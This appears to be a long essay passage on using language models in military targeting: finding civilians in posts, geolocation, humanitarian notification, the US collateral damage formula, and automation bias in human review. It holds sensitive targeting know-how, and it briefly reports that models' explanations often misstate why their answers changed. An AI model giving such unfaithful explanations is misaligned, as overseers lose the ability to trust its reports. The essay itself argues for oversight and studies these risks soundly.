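Short posts are harder to classify because their writers leave much unsaid. In *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP*, Nemkova, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) asked six models to identify human rights violations, such as the killing of civilians, in 1,000 Telegram posts and a set of English news reports. According to *Comparing LLM Text Annotation Skills* (2025), 966 of the posts were in Russian and 34 in Ukrainian, and even native speakers had to interpret implicit cues to label them. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini Flash 2.0 missed about 28% to 35% of the violations and wrongly flagged 5% to 8% of the texts without violations.

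Half the texts in that test described violations, a far larger share than in an ordinary feed. If 100 posts out of 10,000 mattered, a model that missed 30% of them and wrongly flagged 6% of the rest would find 70 and raise 594 false alarms. Analysts would read about ten flagged posts for each one that mattered, and would never see the 30 that the model missed.

A model's answer can also depend on the language of the instruction. The two small open-weight models that Nemkova and colleagues tested gave very different results on identical posts when the instruction's language changed, for example from English to Burmese. The larger models' results varied less. Current models' answers to questions of opinion also vary with language. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement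 with statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. The models favoured Ukraine by 70 points out of a possible 100 in Ukrainian, but by only 45 in Russian. Staff can reduce this problem by keeping the instruction in one language and asking for a place, a date and a number rather than who is to blame.

Loaded wording in the report itself can have a similar effect. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, asked models to sort 1,000 events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon into categories that included battles and violence against civilians. Four small general-purpose models were right 62% to 79% of the time. Adding phrases that made one side sound illegitimate changed up to 67% of their answers in Cameroon and 34% in Nigeria. Two models trained on ACLED's African records were right at least 94% of the time, and such phrases hardly affected them. But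 they still treated violence by state forces as legitimate more often than the same acts by other armed groups. Analysts who rely on such labels could mistake a report of soldiers shooting villagers for a report of a battle.

### Putting a place on the map

Cafferata, Demarco and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response*, tested how well models find place names in 467 English humanitarian documents. GPT-5 found 99% of them, and 87% of the names it marked were correct. Many mistakes in such tests are place names that don't refer to a location, such as "Argentina" in "the Ambassador of Argentina". GPT-4o found 86% of the names when it returned a list, but 96% when it copied out the text and marked each name. These figures may be slightly too high, because people built the answer key partly by reviewing models' output, so it could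 lack names that every system missed.

Locating the names was harder. An LLM that could search GeoNames, a public database of places, matched 82% of 969 names to a point within 161 kilometres of the right one. That may be accurate enough to decide which province needs food, but not to protect a building. The model chose exactly the right entry for 79% of the names, but even the right entry for a town is usually a single point representing the whole town. The model also matched "eastern South Sudan" to the state of Eastern Equatoria, which is only part of the area. It failed to place names within 161 kilometres more often in low-income countries (25%) than in high-income ones (7%).

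Photographs sometimes help to pinpoint a place whose location is already known to within a few hundred metres. *DisasterTD* (2026) uses a model to read place names in disaster images from social media, which it did correctly 88% of the time. It located fewer images correctly as the permitted error shrank from 1,000 metres to 50, but the true location was usually among its candidates. Software should therefore show the analyst every candidate. If a message could refer to either of two schools, staff can treat both as occupied until they have ruled one out.

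Cafferata and colleagues argue that when experts review a model's results, missed place names matter more than wrong ones. A reviewer can dismiss a wrong place name in seconds, but will not know about a place the model left out.

### Duplicates, invented details and the source passage

GDELT creates several rows for a single news event, one for each pair of actors and each type of action, so counting rows overstates the amount of evidence. Semnani and colleagues did not try to merge reports of the same event from different articles, so their scores don't measure how well this can be done. When staff are looking for civilians, merging reports of different events or places is more dangerous than leaving duplicates, because it can hide a second shelter. It is safer to group similar messages and keep every original available than to delete apparent copies.

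Models can also add details that are not in the source. Muki and Owolabi found that when loaded wording changed a model's answer, the model's explanation often did not reflect the real cause. An explanation is therefore a poor substitute for the source passage. *Causal Evidence Extraction and Triangulation in Crisis Reports using Large Language Models* (Zhang and Oussalah, 2026) extracts the effects of aid programmes from reports on ReliefWeb, a UN information service, and links each finding to the text that supports it. On 100 reports labelled by experts, the best commercial model reached an F1 score of 90.7, and a small open model with extra training reached 94.2. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri, 2025) similarly attaches citations to each answer.

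Ordinary software can catch invented quotations by checking that each quoted passage appears in the document. A person still has to read the passage, preferably in the original language, to catch a real quotation that the model has misunderstood.

### How aid organisations tell militaries where they are

Aid groups also send militaries their locations through humanitarian notification. *Humanitarian Notification Systems (HNS)*, a guide by the Norwegian Refugee Council (NRC), describes the usual procedure. An organisation gives the UN the coordinates and a description of a site or convoy. The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, passes them to a contact in each participating force, which ideally confirms receipt. NRC recommends giving 24 hours' notice of a convoy so that planners can take it into account. The Red Cross and Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) make their own arrangements with militaries,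 so a reviewer who checks only OCHA's list may miss their hospitals.

*Enhancing the security of civilians in conflict* (Gillard, 2024), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, explains that notification has no legal effect, so a clinic is protected whether or not anyone has notified the warring parties of it. After the Saudi-led coalition struck a detention facility in Yemen in 2022, coalition officials tried to justify the attack by saying that nobody had notified them of the site. The Norwegian Refugee Council advises against calling lists of notified sites "no-strike lists", because the name suggests that everything else is a legitimate target.

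The lists contain errors. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law notes that senders declare the sites themselves and OCHA does not verify them. Aid workers interviewed for an article by GISF, a network for aid groups' security staff, described systems that sent militaries the wrong coordinates. Organisations are also slow to remove old sites, partly because they fear that removal will make a site more vulnerable. If fighters take over a warehouse, deleting it from the list could give the other side intelligence. Some systems avoid this by removing old entries at regular intervals without giving reasons.

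Even correct information often fails to reach the people who need it. The Global Observatory's *Improving “Notification” Critical to Safe Humanitarian Work* (2019) reports that the coalition bombed an MSF facility in Yemen in June 2018 after receiving its coordinates every week for more than two months. US forces had MSF's coordinates before they attacked its hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. In December of that year, the coalition bombed an MSF clinic in Taiz, Yemen, that was on the no-strike list and had a logo on its roof. Lewis's *Improving Protection of Humanitarian Organizations in Armed Conflict* (2022) says MSF called its Saudi military contact during the air raid to try to stop it. A better search tool would not have helped in these cases unless it put the warning in front of the people about to attack. Still, an aid worker interviewed for GISF said that without notification,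 "for sure some of our convoys would have been whacked".

### CNA's standard format

Every conflict has had its own forms, deadlines and software for notification, which leads to delays, duplicates and copying errors. CNA has proposed a common format called the Human Security Information System. Aid groups would enter and update their own sites, and others could add schools, water plants and heritage sites. Militaries could import the records directly into their systems over data links such as Link 16, which aircraft and ships already use to share positions. The system would use a blockchain, a shared record in which nobody can secretly alter past entries, so investigators could later see who had received a warning and when.

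CNA also wants analysts to use the records when they build a pattern of life, to find innocent explanations like those missing before the Kabul strike.

The US development agency, USAID, led work on a prototype with MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, CNA and Stanford. Stanford Law School's *Humanitarian Notification Systems* says its team finished in January 2023 and delivered a guidebook. The sources describe what the prototype should improve but give no results from its use in a war. A blockchain can preserve a wrong coordinate, so somebody would still have to check the entries.

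A longer list is not necessarily more useful. Aid groups and the UN have notified more than 28,000 sites in Yemen, including cement factories and at times supermarkets that UN staff were visiting. The Chatham House paper recommends short lists, because militaries can't process so many sites and aid groups can't vouch for places they don't control. Software can compare 28,000 points with a target list in moments, which weakens the objection about volume, but it doesn't make the entries more reliable. A force could keep the sites that aid groups control separate from the rest, so that errors about supermarkets don't lead staff to distrust the entries for hospitals.

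### Planted reports

Either side may post false information about where civilians are, faking signs of them to shield a target or claiming that a district is empty so that an attack goes ahead. Researchers have trouble measuring how well software detects campaigns of false posts, because nobody has a complete record of which posts on the real platforms were planted. *TeleTwin* (2026) addresses this with a simulated version of Telegram, where researchers insert campaigns and test whether detectors find them. A detector that succeeds in the simulation could still miss a new campaign.

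A model can also pick up propaganda during training. Chupilkin cites research showing that Chinese state-coordinated media appears in training data and that further training on such material can shift a model's answers. His own results are consistent with this explanation but do not show where any particular answer came from.

A model's output may delay a strike but never clear a target for attack, and the same rule suits unverified posts. If a report that everyone has left is false, acting on it could kill the people who stayed. Forwarded copies of a claim do not independently confirm it, and neither do several accounts that all rely on it.

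### People who leave no trace

RAND's warning that old, poor and rural people post less applies to every step above, because a model can't translate or locate a message that nobody wrote. In war, people may also be silent because the power or network is down, or because they are afraid to reveal where they are. Aid groups may deliberately withhold information too. Some medical organisations stayed out of the notification system in Syria because they feared the information would be used to target them.

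Even a perfect model can miss most of the sites where civilians are present. If 200 of 1,000 sites have civilians, but only one in five of those 200 leaves any trace in the text that staff collect, the model would find 40 sites. Of the 960 on which it found nothing, 160 would have civilians, or about 17%, compared with 20% of all sites before the search. The search would be worth doing for the 40 sites it finds, but finding nothing about the others would be almost no evidence that they have no civilians.

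When a search finds no signs of civilians, a useful record includes the sources, languages and dates searched, and whether people in the area had power and a phone or internet connection at the time. If the area was offline, staff need another way to check for civilians, such as calling a local aid group or watching the site for longer.

### When the data is used to attack people

The strongest objection to collecting this information is that it can help an attacker find the people it is meant to protect. Lewis writes that dozens of Syrian and Russian airstrikes on medical facilities in Syria appear to have been deliberate or reckless. Some clinics supported by MSF refused to let MSF share their locations because they expected to become targets. NRC reports that forces have also placed military equipment near notified sites to shield the equipment. LLMs add to the danger by making it easier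 to combine scattered posts. One message might mention a basement and another a relative's name, and together they could show where a particular person is hiding.

The proposed safeguards mostly limit who may receive the data and what they may do with it. NRC wants agreements that commit militaries to using notifications only for protection and that specify how entries expire. In a guide for aid groups in Iraq, OCHA promised that the data would serve no other purpose, but warned that a third party could intercept it. In the USAID prototype, senders choose which organisations receive their reports and can request confirmation. Khlaaf and colleagues would go further and bar the use of personal data to train commercial models.

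None of these measures can stop a force acting in bad faith from using the coordinates to attack a clinic. An audit trail may show that the force had the coordinates, but that could only help investigators after the attack. Aid groups are therefore right to decide for each conflict whether to take part, and a military should not treat their refusal as a sign that they have something to hide.

Residents who post online have even less control, because they have made no agreement with anyone. A force that searches their posts to protect civilians can at least limit what it collects. To keep a school off the target list, staff need its location, the date of the report and a rough number of people there. They need to keep the original post until they have checked it, but they do not need to keep the writer's name or build a profile of the account.

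## Estimating how many civilians a strike would harm

After searching for civilians, staff predict how many the strike would kill or injure. The US procedure, collateral damage estimation (CDE), ends by multiplying a few numbers for each building. The result depends mostly on what staff believe the building is and how many people they think are inside, and foundation models can help staff judge both. The accuracy of these estimates is largely unknown because the Pentagon has not published a comparison of its predictions with the casualties that followed.

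### The five levels

The fullest public account of the procedure is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that the Pentagon has since revised. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites a revision from July 2024, but the course still teaches the same five levels as the 2015 version. Students qualify as analysts after five days if they score at least 80% on both a practical and a written exam.

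| Level | Name | What the analyst asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial analysis | Has someone positively identified the target, and is anything civilian within reach of any conventional weapon? |
| 2 | General analysis | Is anything civilian within reach of precision-guided weapons as a group? |
| 3 | Weaponeering analysis | Is anything civilian within reach of the particular weapon planned? |
| 4 | Refined analysis | Given how the nearby buildings are constructed, can a change of weapon or method spare them? |
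| 5 | Casualty analysis | How many civilians would the strike harm, and who has to approve it? |

At each of the first four levels, the analyst rates the risk "low" or "high". If the rating is low, the analysis ends. Otherwise, the proposal goes on to a more detailed level, so only Level 5 can end in a final rating of "high".

A "low" rating still allows some risk. For the first three levels, the Joint Chiefs of Staff set the edge of the danger area at the distance where an unprotected person standing in the open has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. The analyst does not count people just beyond that edge, although a few of them could be hurt.

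Staff must produce a casualty estimate in any of these cases:

- The first four levels do not bring the rating down to low.
- The target is dual-use, meaning that it also serves civilians.
- Human shields are at the target who are there against their will or without knowing it, or whose status is unclear.
- The strike could release a chemical, biological or radiological hazard, or cause an environmental one, and planners cannot prevent it.

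These conditions can leave the people inside a mislabelled target out of the estimate. If the record describes a building as purely military and nothing civilian is nearby, the analyst stops at Level 1 and nobody estimates casualties. Even at Level 5, the analyst enters the civilian buildings around the target, but enters the target itself only if it is dual-use. Under the 2015 rules, the estimate would therefore leave out any children inside a school recorded as a naval facility, as in Minab.

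### Who has to approve

Analysts estimate civilian casualties separately for day, night and special events such as a market or a religious holiday. In 2015 they compared each estimate with the noncombatant casualty cutoff value in the rules of engagement. If at least one estimate was at or below the cutoff, the rating was low, but the strike could go ahead only at the times when the estimate met the cutoff, and the file might include a restriction such as "Night attack only". If every estimate was above the cutoff, the rating was high and the decision went to the defence secretary or the president, unless they had delegated it.

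Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who helped run the campaign against ISIS, told Defense Daily that the cutoffs grew out of the missed chance to kill Mullah Omar on 7 October 2001. A military lawyer had stopped the attack because nobody could prove that the four people around Omar were bodyguards. Central Command later held a conference to agree on limits in advance, so that a commander with a limit of six and an estimate of four would not have to argue with the lawyers.

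Sending a decision to a higher authority does not guarantee that anyone will reexamine it. Gersten recalls asking Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, for authority to exceed the usual limit, such as a cutoff of 15. He says Austin told him "100 times out of 100" to do what he thought best. Gersten presents this as proper trust in a commander's judgement. Someone checking whether review protects civilians could ask how often the higher authority has refused or changed a proposal.

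The Pentagon dropped civilian casualty cutoffs from its doctrine in 2018, and a spokesman said they had been neither effective nor useful. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, told Defense Daily that civilian harm falls when commanders set a low cutoff. The article gives no figures to support this, and commanders may choose low cutoffs for campaigns that are already less dangerous to civilians. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued more modestly that setting a number forces people to discuss how much harm they will accept.

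The rules of engagement still tie approval to expected civilian harm, so a reviewer needs to know the limits for the particular operation. Seeing earlier versions of the estimate also helps. If the first estimate was 11 civilians harmed, the limit was 10 and a later estimate was 9, someone should explain which assumption changed and what evidence supported the change.

### The casualty formula

The formula in the 2015 instruction, converted to metric units, is:

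**Expected casualties = the sum, over all affected buildings, of floor area × people per square metre at that hour × share of them expected to be harmed**

The floor area is the building's length times its width times the number of floors, which analysts usually measure from imagery.

The number of people per square metre comes from a table for the country or region. The table has a row for each type of building and columns for day, night and special events. Regional commands are responsible for the tables and set priorities for them with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre. If staff have better local information, such as pattern-of-life observations, they use it instead.

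The estimated share of civilians harmed combines two numbers. The first is the fraction of the building inside the danger area, which the analyst judges to the nearest 5%. The second is a casualty factor that depends on the circumstances of the strike. This factor is a coarse approximation because it has only two possible values.

The analyst sums the results for all the buildings, adds any human shields and the output of separate models for hazards such as toxic clouds or floods, and rounds the total up to a whole number. The total covers both deaths and injuries.

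To see which term matters most, consider a building with 1,500 square metres of floor. All the numbers here are invented.

| Recorded use | Floor area | People per m² | People inside | Share harmed | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 1,500 m² | 0.001 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| School in session | 1,500 m² | 0.1 | 150 | 0.5 | 75 |

The building and the weapon are the same in both rows, but the label changes the estimate from under 1 to 75. Mistakes in the other terms have small effects by comparison. If the analyst overestimates the floor area by 10%, the school's figure rises from 75 to 82.5. If the record wrongly labels the school a warehouse, the estimate is only 1.5 even if the analyst assumes that everyone inside will be harmed. A reviewer with ten minutes should therefore check the evidence for the label before the multiplication.

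A wrong label can also change who decides and when the strike happens. If the limit were 10 casualties, the local commander could decide whether to strike the warehouse, but a strike on the school would have to go to a higher commander or wait until the pupils had gone home.

The time of a strike can affect the estimate nearly as much as the type of building. An analyst who assumed a Western weekend could correctly identify the school in Minab and still estimate that almost nobody would be there on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. War can also reverse the usual pattern. If lessons have stopped and displaced families sleep in the classrooms, the standard occupancy table may still list the school as empty at night. A "night attack only" restriction would then put the strike at the time when the most people are inside.

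### What the calculation leaves to chance

The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell analysts never to present the estimate as a precise "casualty count". The calculation assumes that weapons work as designed. It leaves out unpredictable passing cars and pedestrians, although staff should account for predictable crowds, such as at a football match. It also leaves out secondary explosions, for example from ammunition stored in the target. If the imagery is 90 days old or more, the analyst must tell the commander about the added risk.

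According to a footnote in the instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. This fits CNA's findings from Afghanistan and limits what a better formula could achieve.

On 17 March 2017, the US dropped a bomb on two ISIS snipers who were firing at Iraqi troops from the second floor of a building in Mosul. According to the Pentagon, the bomb set off explosives that ISIS had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Defense Daily reports that bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. Planners skipped even an informal estimate of civilian harm, because the troops were in immediate danger and a pattern-of-life analysis suggested that civilians were unlikely to be inside.

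The investigating officer, Brigadier General Matthew Isler, concluded that the general who approved the strike had not known about the civilians and would have refused if he had. A casualty formula would have helped little by itself, because it would have given a figure close to zero if the number of people inside was entered as "probably nobody", and it would not have included the planted explosives. The planners needed to know how old their information about the occupants was.

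The Joint Chiefs describe the shortened field estimate, which is often spoken, as a "degraded" form of the procedure that carries more risk. They want each one recorded for later analysis, and a certified analyst in the chain that approves it. Some direct-fire weapons, such as tank guns and aircraft cannon, need no formal estimate. The collateral damage estimation (CDE) files from a campaign therefore do not cover every attack that endangered civilians.

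### Estimating occupancy from phone signals

Israel has used phone data to estimate how many people remain in buildings in Gaza. According to Just Security, the Israeli military divides the territory into 620 sectors, each the size of several city blocks. Software compares phone and Wi-Fi use in a sector with prewar levels to estimate what share of the residents are still there. Officers then assume that the same share of each building's residents remains.

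This method can estimate a sector's population correctly and still be wrong about every building in it. Suppose 100 buildings each had 40 residents before the war, and phone data correctly indicate that a quarter of the 4,000 people remain. The estimate for each building is then 10. But if the remaining 1,000 people have gathered in 25 buildings, with 40 in each, the other 75 are empty. Dead batteries and damaged phone networks would lower the estimate further, and the method cannot detect that displaced people have moved into a particular house.

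In +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty*, intelligence sources said the Israeli army bombed homes and killed families while its records showed the homes as empty or nearly empty. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) also concludes that Israel's digital tools, including one for estimating the number of civilians in an area, appear to rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. Israel's military, the IDF (2025), has said that New York Times reporting on its operations in the first weeks of the war contained inaccuracies and claims without enough context.

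Phone data can reveal people whom staff did not expect. For example, twenty active phones in a supposedly empty building are a good reason to hold the strike and check for people inside.

### What is known about accuracy

Critics suspect that US estimates are systematically too low. Defense Daily's coverage of this concern draws on *Civilian Casualties*, a 2018 Just Security article that Larry Lewis of CNA co-wrote. The article says the estimation procedure "has never been calibrated with real world data", meaning that nobody has systematically compared its predictions with what happened. The article doesn't provide such a comparison either. After a strike, drone video may show a few bodies while dozens more people lie under the rubble. If planners base their expectations on these incomplete counts, their next estimates will be too low as well.

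The article acknowledges that estimates may be too high for some kinds of strike. Its main example of unanticipated casualties is Mosul, where US investigators attributed 105 civilian deaths to a bomb. One disaster cannot show that estimates are generally too low, because disasters are the strikes most likely to be investigated. Systematic underestimation is plausible, but the article does not measure it.

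Lewis later told Defense Daily that his team had observed differences between predicted and actual outcomes, but the newspaper gives no figures. Marc Garlasco of PAX, a Dutch organisation that works to protect civilians, said the military never checked predicted deaths against actual ones because it had stopped investigating on the ground in 2015. When Garlasco worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the population figures came from old censuses.

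The Pentagon says that its process is rigorous and that it regularly updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. A spokesman said it was generally impractical to isolate how much a single software tool reduces civilian casualties, because many other things also affect them. That is reasonable, but the Pentagon can check whether predictions match outcomes without isolating a tool's effect. It needs only the predicted and actual civilian casualties for each strike. Better data on weapons also would not correct a table that underestimates how many people are in a building.

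Even the number of people killed is often disputed. CNA's *From Aspiration to Action* (2024) reports that the US-led coalition counted about 1,300 civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2019, while Airwars estimated between 8,000 and 13,000. For 2025, the Pentagon counted 153 civilians killed, all in three airstrikes in Yemen. According to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), Airwars had reported that at least 258 may have died in the Yemen campaign. The Pentagon made no site visits and interviewed nobody for its count, and it was still assessing 15 other incidents.

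These figures show how much the choice of count matters, though they compare one count with another and do not show what planners had predicted. If planners had expected 3,000 deaths in Iraq and Syria, their estimate would look too high against the official count and far too low against the Airwars count.

### Calibrating estimates against confirmed casualties

To calibrate its estimates, a force has to save each prediction before the strike, along with the building type, the hour and the source of the occupancy figure. Once investigators have confirmed the casualties, analysts compare the two numbers. They should do this for groups of similar strikes, because an overall average can hide errors in opposite directions. In this invented example, a force has reviewed 100 strikes:

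| Place struck | Strikes | Predicted casualties | Confirmed casualties | Confirmed ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | 40 | 30 | 105 | 3.5 |
| Industrial sites | 40 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Open ground | 20 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 120 | 2.4 |

Multiplying every future estimate by 2.4 would leave the estimates for homes too low and make the others too high. Correcting each group separately would be better, after checking that one catastrophic strike does not account for most of the difference.

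Multiplying an estimate of zero by a correction factor still gives zero, and CNA found that in most past cases of civilian harm the people approving the attack had expected none. When the estimate is zero, analysts need to know how often that estimate is wrong. Suppose 900 strikes had an estimate of zero, and 45 of them harmed an average of four civilians each. The average over all 900 is 0.2 casualties per strike, and the next commander who sees an estimate of zero should be told that about one such strike in 20 has harmed civilians.

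When an estimate is wrong, analysts can find the cause by rerunning the formula with corrected information. If changing "warehouse" to "school" brings the prediction close to the confirmed figure, the label was wrong and the density table may be fine. If the label was right but twice as many people were inside as estimated, the table or the pattern of life needs correcting. If the weapon missed, changing the occupancy figures to compensate would make later estimates worse.

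Predicted and actual casualties also have to be counted the same way. CDE predicts deaths and injuries together, but public counts often give only deaths. The Pentagon's total for 2025 was 153 killed and 243 injured, or 396 casualties. Comparing predictions with only the 153 deaths would make the procedure look more cautious than it is.

A model calibrated on official counts could repeat the military's undercounting. When The New York Times examined Pentagon records and visited strike sites, it found hundreds of uncounted deaths, some of them in cases that the military had dismissed. A force that calibrated only on confirmed cases would score a model as correct for predicting no deaths in those dismissed cases. It should repeat the calibration with independent counts and give commanders both results. It should also investigate a random sample of strikes that drew no complaint, to estimate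 how many deaths go unreported.

### Where a model can help

The worked example suggests starting with the building's use. Once a model has found evidence of how the building is used in images, registers or local reports, an analyst chooses the matching row in the density table and attaches that evidence. If the sources disagree, the analyst can run the formula for each possible use, which takes seconds.

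A model can also help estimate how many people are in a building at each hour. It might find the school's timetable, the date of a religious holiday or a message saying that families have moved in. The 2015 instruction already requires staff to use a better local estimate when they have one, so this needs no new procedure. The analyst should record the source and date of each change to the estimate.

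CNA's proposed alerts for changes at a site could also prompt staff to revisit an estimate. According to the Joint Chiefs, an estimate based on observation is valid only while the observation continues. Palantir's engineers told Air & Space Forces Magazine that their AI can track civilians passing through an area, whom the standard calculation leaves out. They showed this in a demonstration, which does not establish how many people the software misses.

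Finally, software can show a range of outcomes instead of a single figure. Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance that the warehouse in the example is a school in session. The average estimate is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 75, or about 8. The commander needs to know that the strike would probably harm nobody or one person, but has a one-in-ten chance of harming about 75. Someone who sees only the average, which is itself an unlikely result, might approve the strike under a limit of 10 without asking for another look at the building.

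Even a 1% chance that the building is a school doubles the average estimate of civilians harmed, from 0.75 to about 1.5. A force can measure how often its labels are wrong by choosing target records at random and checking them against new evidence. That would be a better source for the percentage than a language model's stated confidence. The ranges given with estimates also need checking. If they are supposed to contain 80% of outcomes but contain only 55%, they are too narrow.

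### Why an LLM should not produce the number

An LLM could read the whole file and reply that a strike would harm about six civilians. A reviewer could not tell which building, hour or density produced that number, or whether the model had calculated it. The Joint Chiefs designed the estimation procedure to be simple and repeatable, so that two analysts with the same inputs would get the same answer. But an LLM may give different answers to the same question, especially if the wording changes.

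The errors may also tend to underestimate harm, as when vision-language models undercount objects in drone images. Calibration could correct a consistent bias, but the correction would need to be rechecked whenever the model or its instructions changed.

The best argument for letting a model do the whole calculation is that the existing tables are crude, and a model that uses recent evidence might predict occupancy better. A force could test this by comparing both sets of predictions with the number of people later found to have been present. But the model can estimate occupancy without doing the rest of the calculation. For example, it can propose that a building holds 40 to 60 people at nine in the evening and cite the reports behind that range. The analyst then accepts or changes the range, and ordinary software does the multiplication.

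Central Command told Defense Daily that its collateral damage estimation (CDE) software requires direct input from trained analysts. An LLM that filled in every field automatically would remove that safeguard even if the formula stayed the same, because the model's label for a building could enter the formula without an analyst checking it. Staff should have to confirm the building's use and the number of people inside before the software shows a result. Otherwise they may judge the inputs by whether they like the result.

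### Deaths that come later

The casualty estimate covers people whom the strike itself would hurt. Specialists can also model toxic clouds and floods from broken dams and add those casualties to the total. But the worksheet has no line for patients who die because a hospital loses power, or children who fall ill because a pumping station stops.

Experts disagree about whether planners should count such deaths. *Minimizing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Greenberg, 2024) summarises a discussion among military officers, lawyers and aid workers at the University of Pennsylvania. Some wanted to keep the legal definition of civilian harm narrow. They feared that if commanders had to include second- and third-order effects, these could outweigh the immediate military advantage and make proportionality unworkable to judge. Others said that the military should always recognise the harm, whether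 or not it enters the legal test, because it needs a record to learn from. One gave the example of Israel cutting off power to Gaza, which might cause no immediate injuries but would still disrupt civilian life.

Listing later harm on a separate line would partly address the first group's objection. Planners could see a strike's likely effect on a water system and look for another way to achieve their aim, while lawyers still disagreed about how much of that effect should count in the proportionality judgement.

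A simple model of later harm multiplies the number of people who lose a service by the days they go without it and the extra deaths per person per day. Suppose a strike disables a power station that runs the water pumps for 200,000 people, repairs take 30 days, and the loss of clean water causes one extra death per 100,000 people each day. The estimate is 2 deaths a day for 30 days, or 60. If repairs take 90 days, the estimate is 180, and if backup generators keep the pumps running, it may be close to zero. These numbers are invented, and in a real war the repair time and the extra death rate would be very hard to predict.

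Estimates for single targets can also miss the combined effect of several strikes. If two substations supply a hospital and either can keep it running, the estimated harm from destroying just one is zero, but destroying both closes the hospital. Somebody therefore has to look at the whole target list and track what earlier attacks have damaged.

Lauren Spink of CIVIC told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could model more accurately how weapons would damage critical civilian infrastructure, taking account of terrain and local building materials. This would help predict the physical damage, but predicting later deaths also requires knowing who depends on the damaged equipment. An LLM could search utility records and aid reports for connections such as a clinic that shares a power line with a military base. Engineers who know the network should confirm any connections it finds.

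Until a force has tested a model that predicts later deaths, a list of the affected services is more trustworthy than a predicted death toll. For each service, the list could show how many people rely on it, what backup supply it has and how long that would last, and how long repairs are expected to take. If staff cannot find out whether a hospital has a generator, they should enter "unknown" rather than leave the entry blank.

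## Organising human review so that it can stop a mistaken strike

Checks on records, images and estimates can reveal a school or a family that planners missed, but somebody has to notice the result and hold up the strike. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses at a September 2026 hearing told members of the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. According to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or its suppliers, so the hearing included no official account of how review works.

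Experiments give some support to the warning. People often abandoned a correct answer because a machine gave a different one, though military cadets did so less than half as often as civilians of the same age.

### What a reviewer needs

To catch a mistake, a reviewer needs enough time, information that did not come from the proposal itself, the skill to interpret it, and the authority to refuse without being punished.

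Reviewers need enough time to read the file and, if something looks odd, to ask for a newer image and wait for it. In the 2021 Kabul strike, a child was visible for only two minutes before the launch.

Without independent information, a reviewer can check only whether a proposal is internally consistent. The staff who re-approved the Minab school as a naval facility had an internally consistent record. If a model wrote the brief, the reviewer needs the images and reports it was based on, and preferably a source the model never used.

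Skilled reviewers know the area and how the model fails. A reviewer who knows that Saturday is a school day in Iran, or that detectors miss people who keep still, will question results that look fine to a newcomer.

The experiments below don't show how authority affects reviewers, because none of the volunteers had a commander waiting for an answer. Senior leaders can make refusal feel risky without forbidding it. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described safety and legal practices as "operational risks", and that during the Iran war he ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's lawyers. They don't report that any lawyer withheld an objection as a result. An inspector could look for signs of such pressure by counting how often reviewers refuse strikes and checking what happened afterwards to the careers of those who did.

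### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by accepting a model's label of "barracks" for a school. In an error of omission, a person doesn't look for a problem because the machine gave no warning. People can also reject correct advice, which is called algorithm aversion.

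Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to answer in each of ten rounds. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants changed their answers 23% of the time.

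Knowing a little about AI seemed to make people more willing to follow it. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. A short introductory course might therefore make staff trust AI more. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people rather than following anyone through training.

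The advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, where guessing would average 2.5, and someone who can't tell the planes apart loses little by following the advice.

The participants in Holbrook, Holman and colleagues' *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) were better at their task and had more to lose by deferring to a machine. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each. Half the images carried a symbol for enemies and half a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants then answered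 again and chose whether to fire a missile.

| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After the robot disagreed with them, the online group did worse than chance. The robot had told everyone that it could make mistakes. People who kept their original answer had been more confident in it from the start, and people who thought the robot was intelligent changed their answers more often. Participants were somewhat less willing to change from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian".

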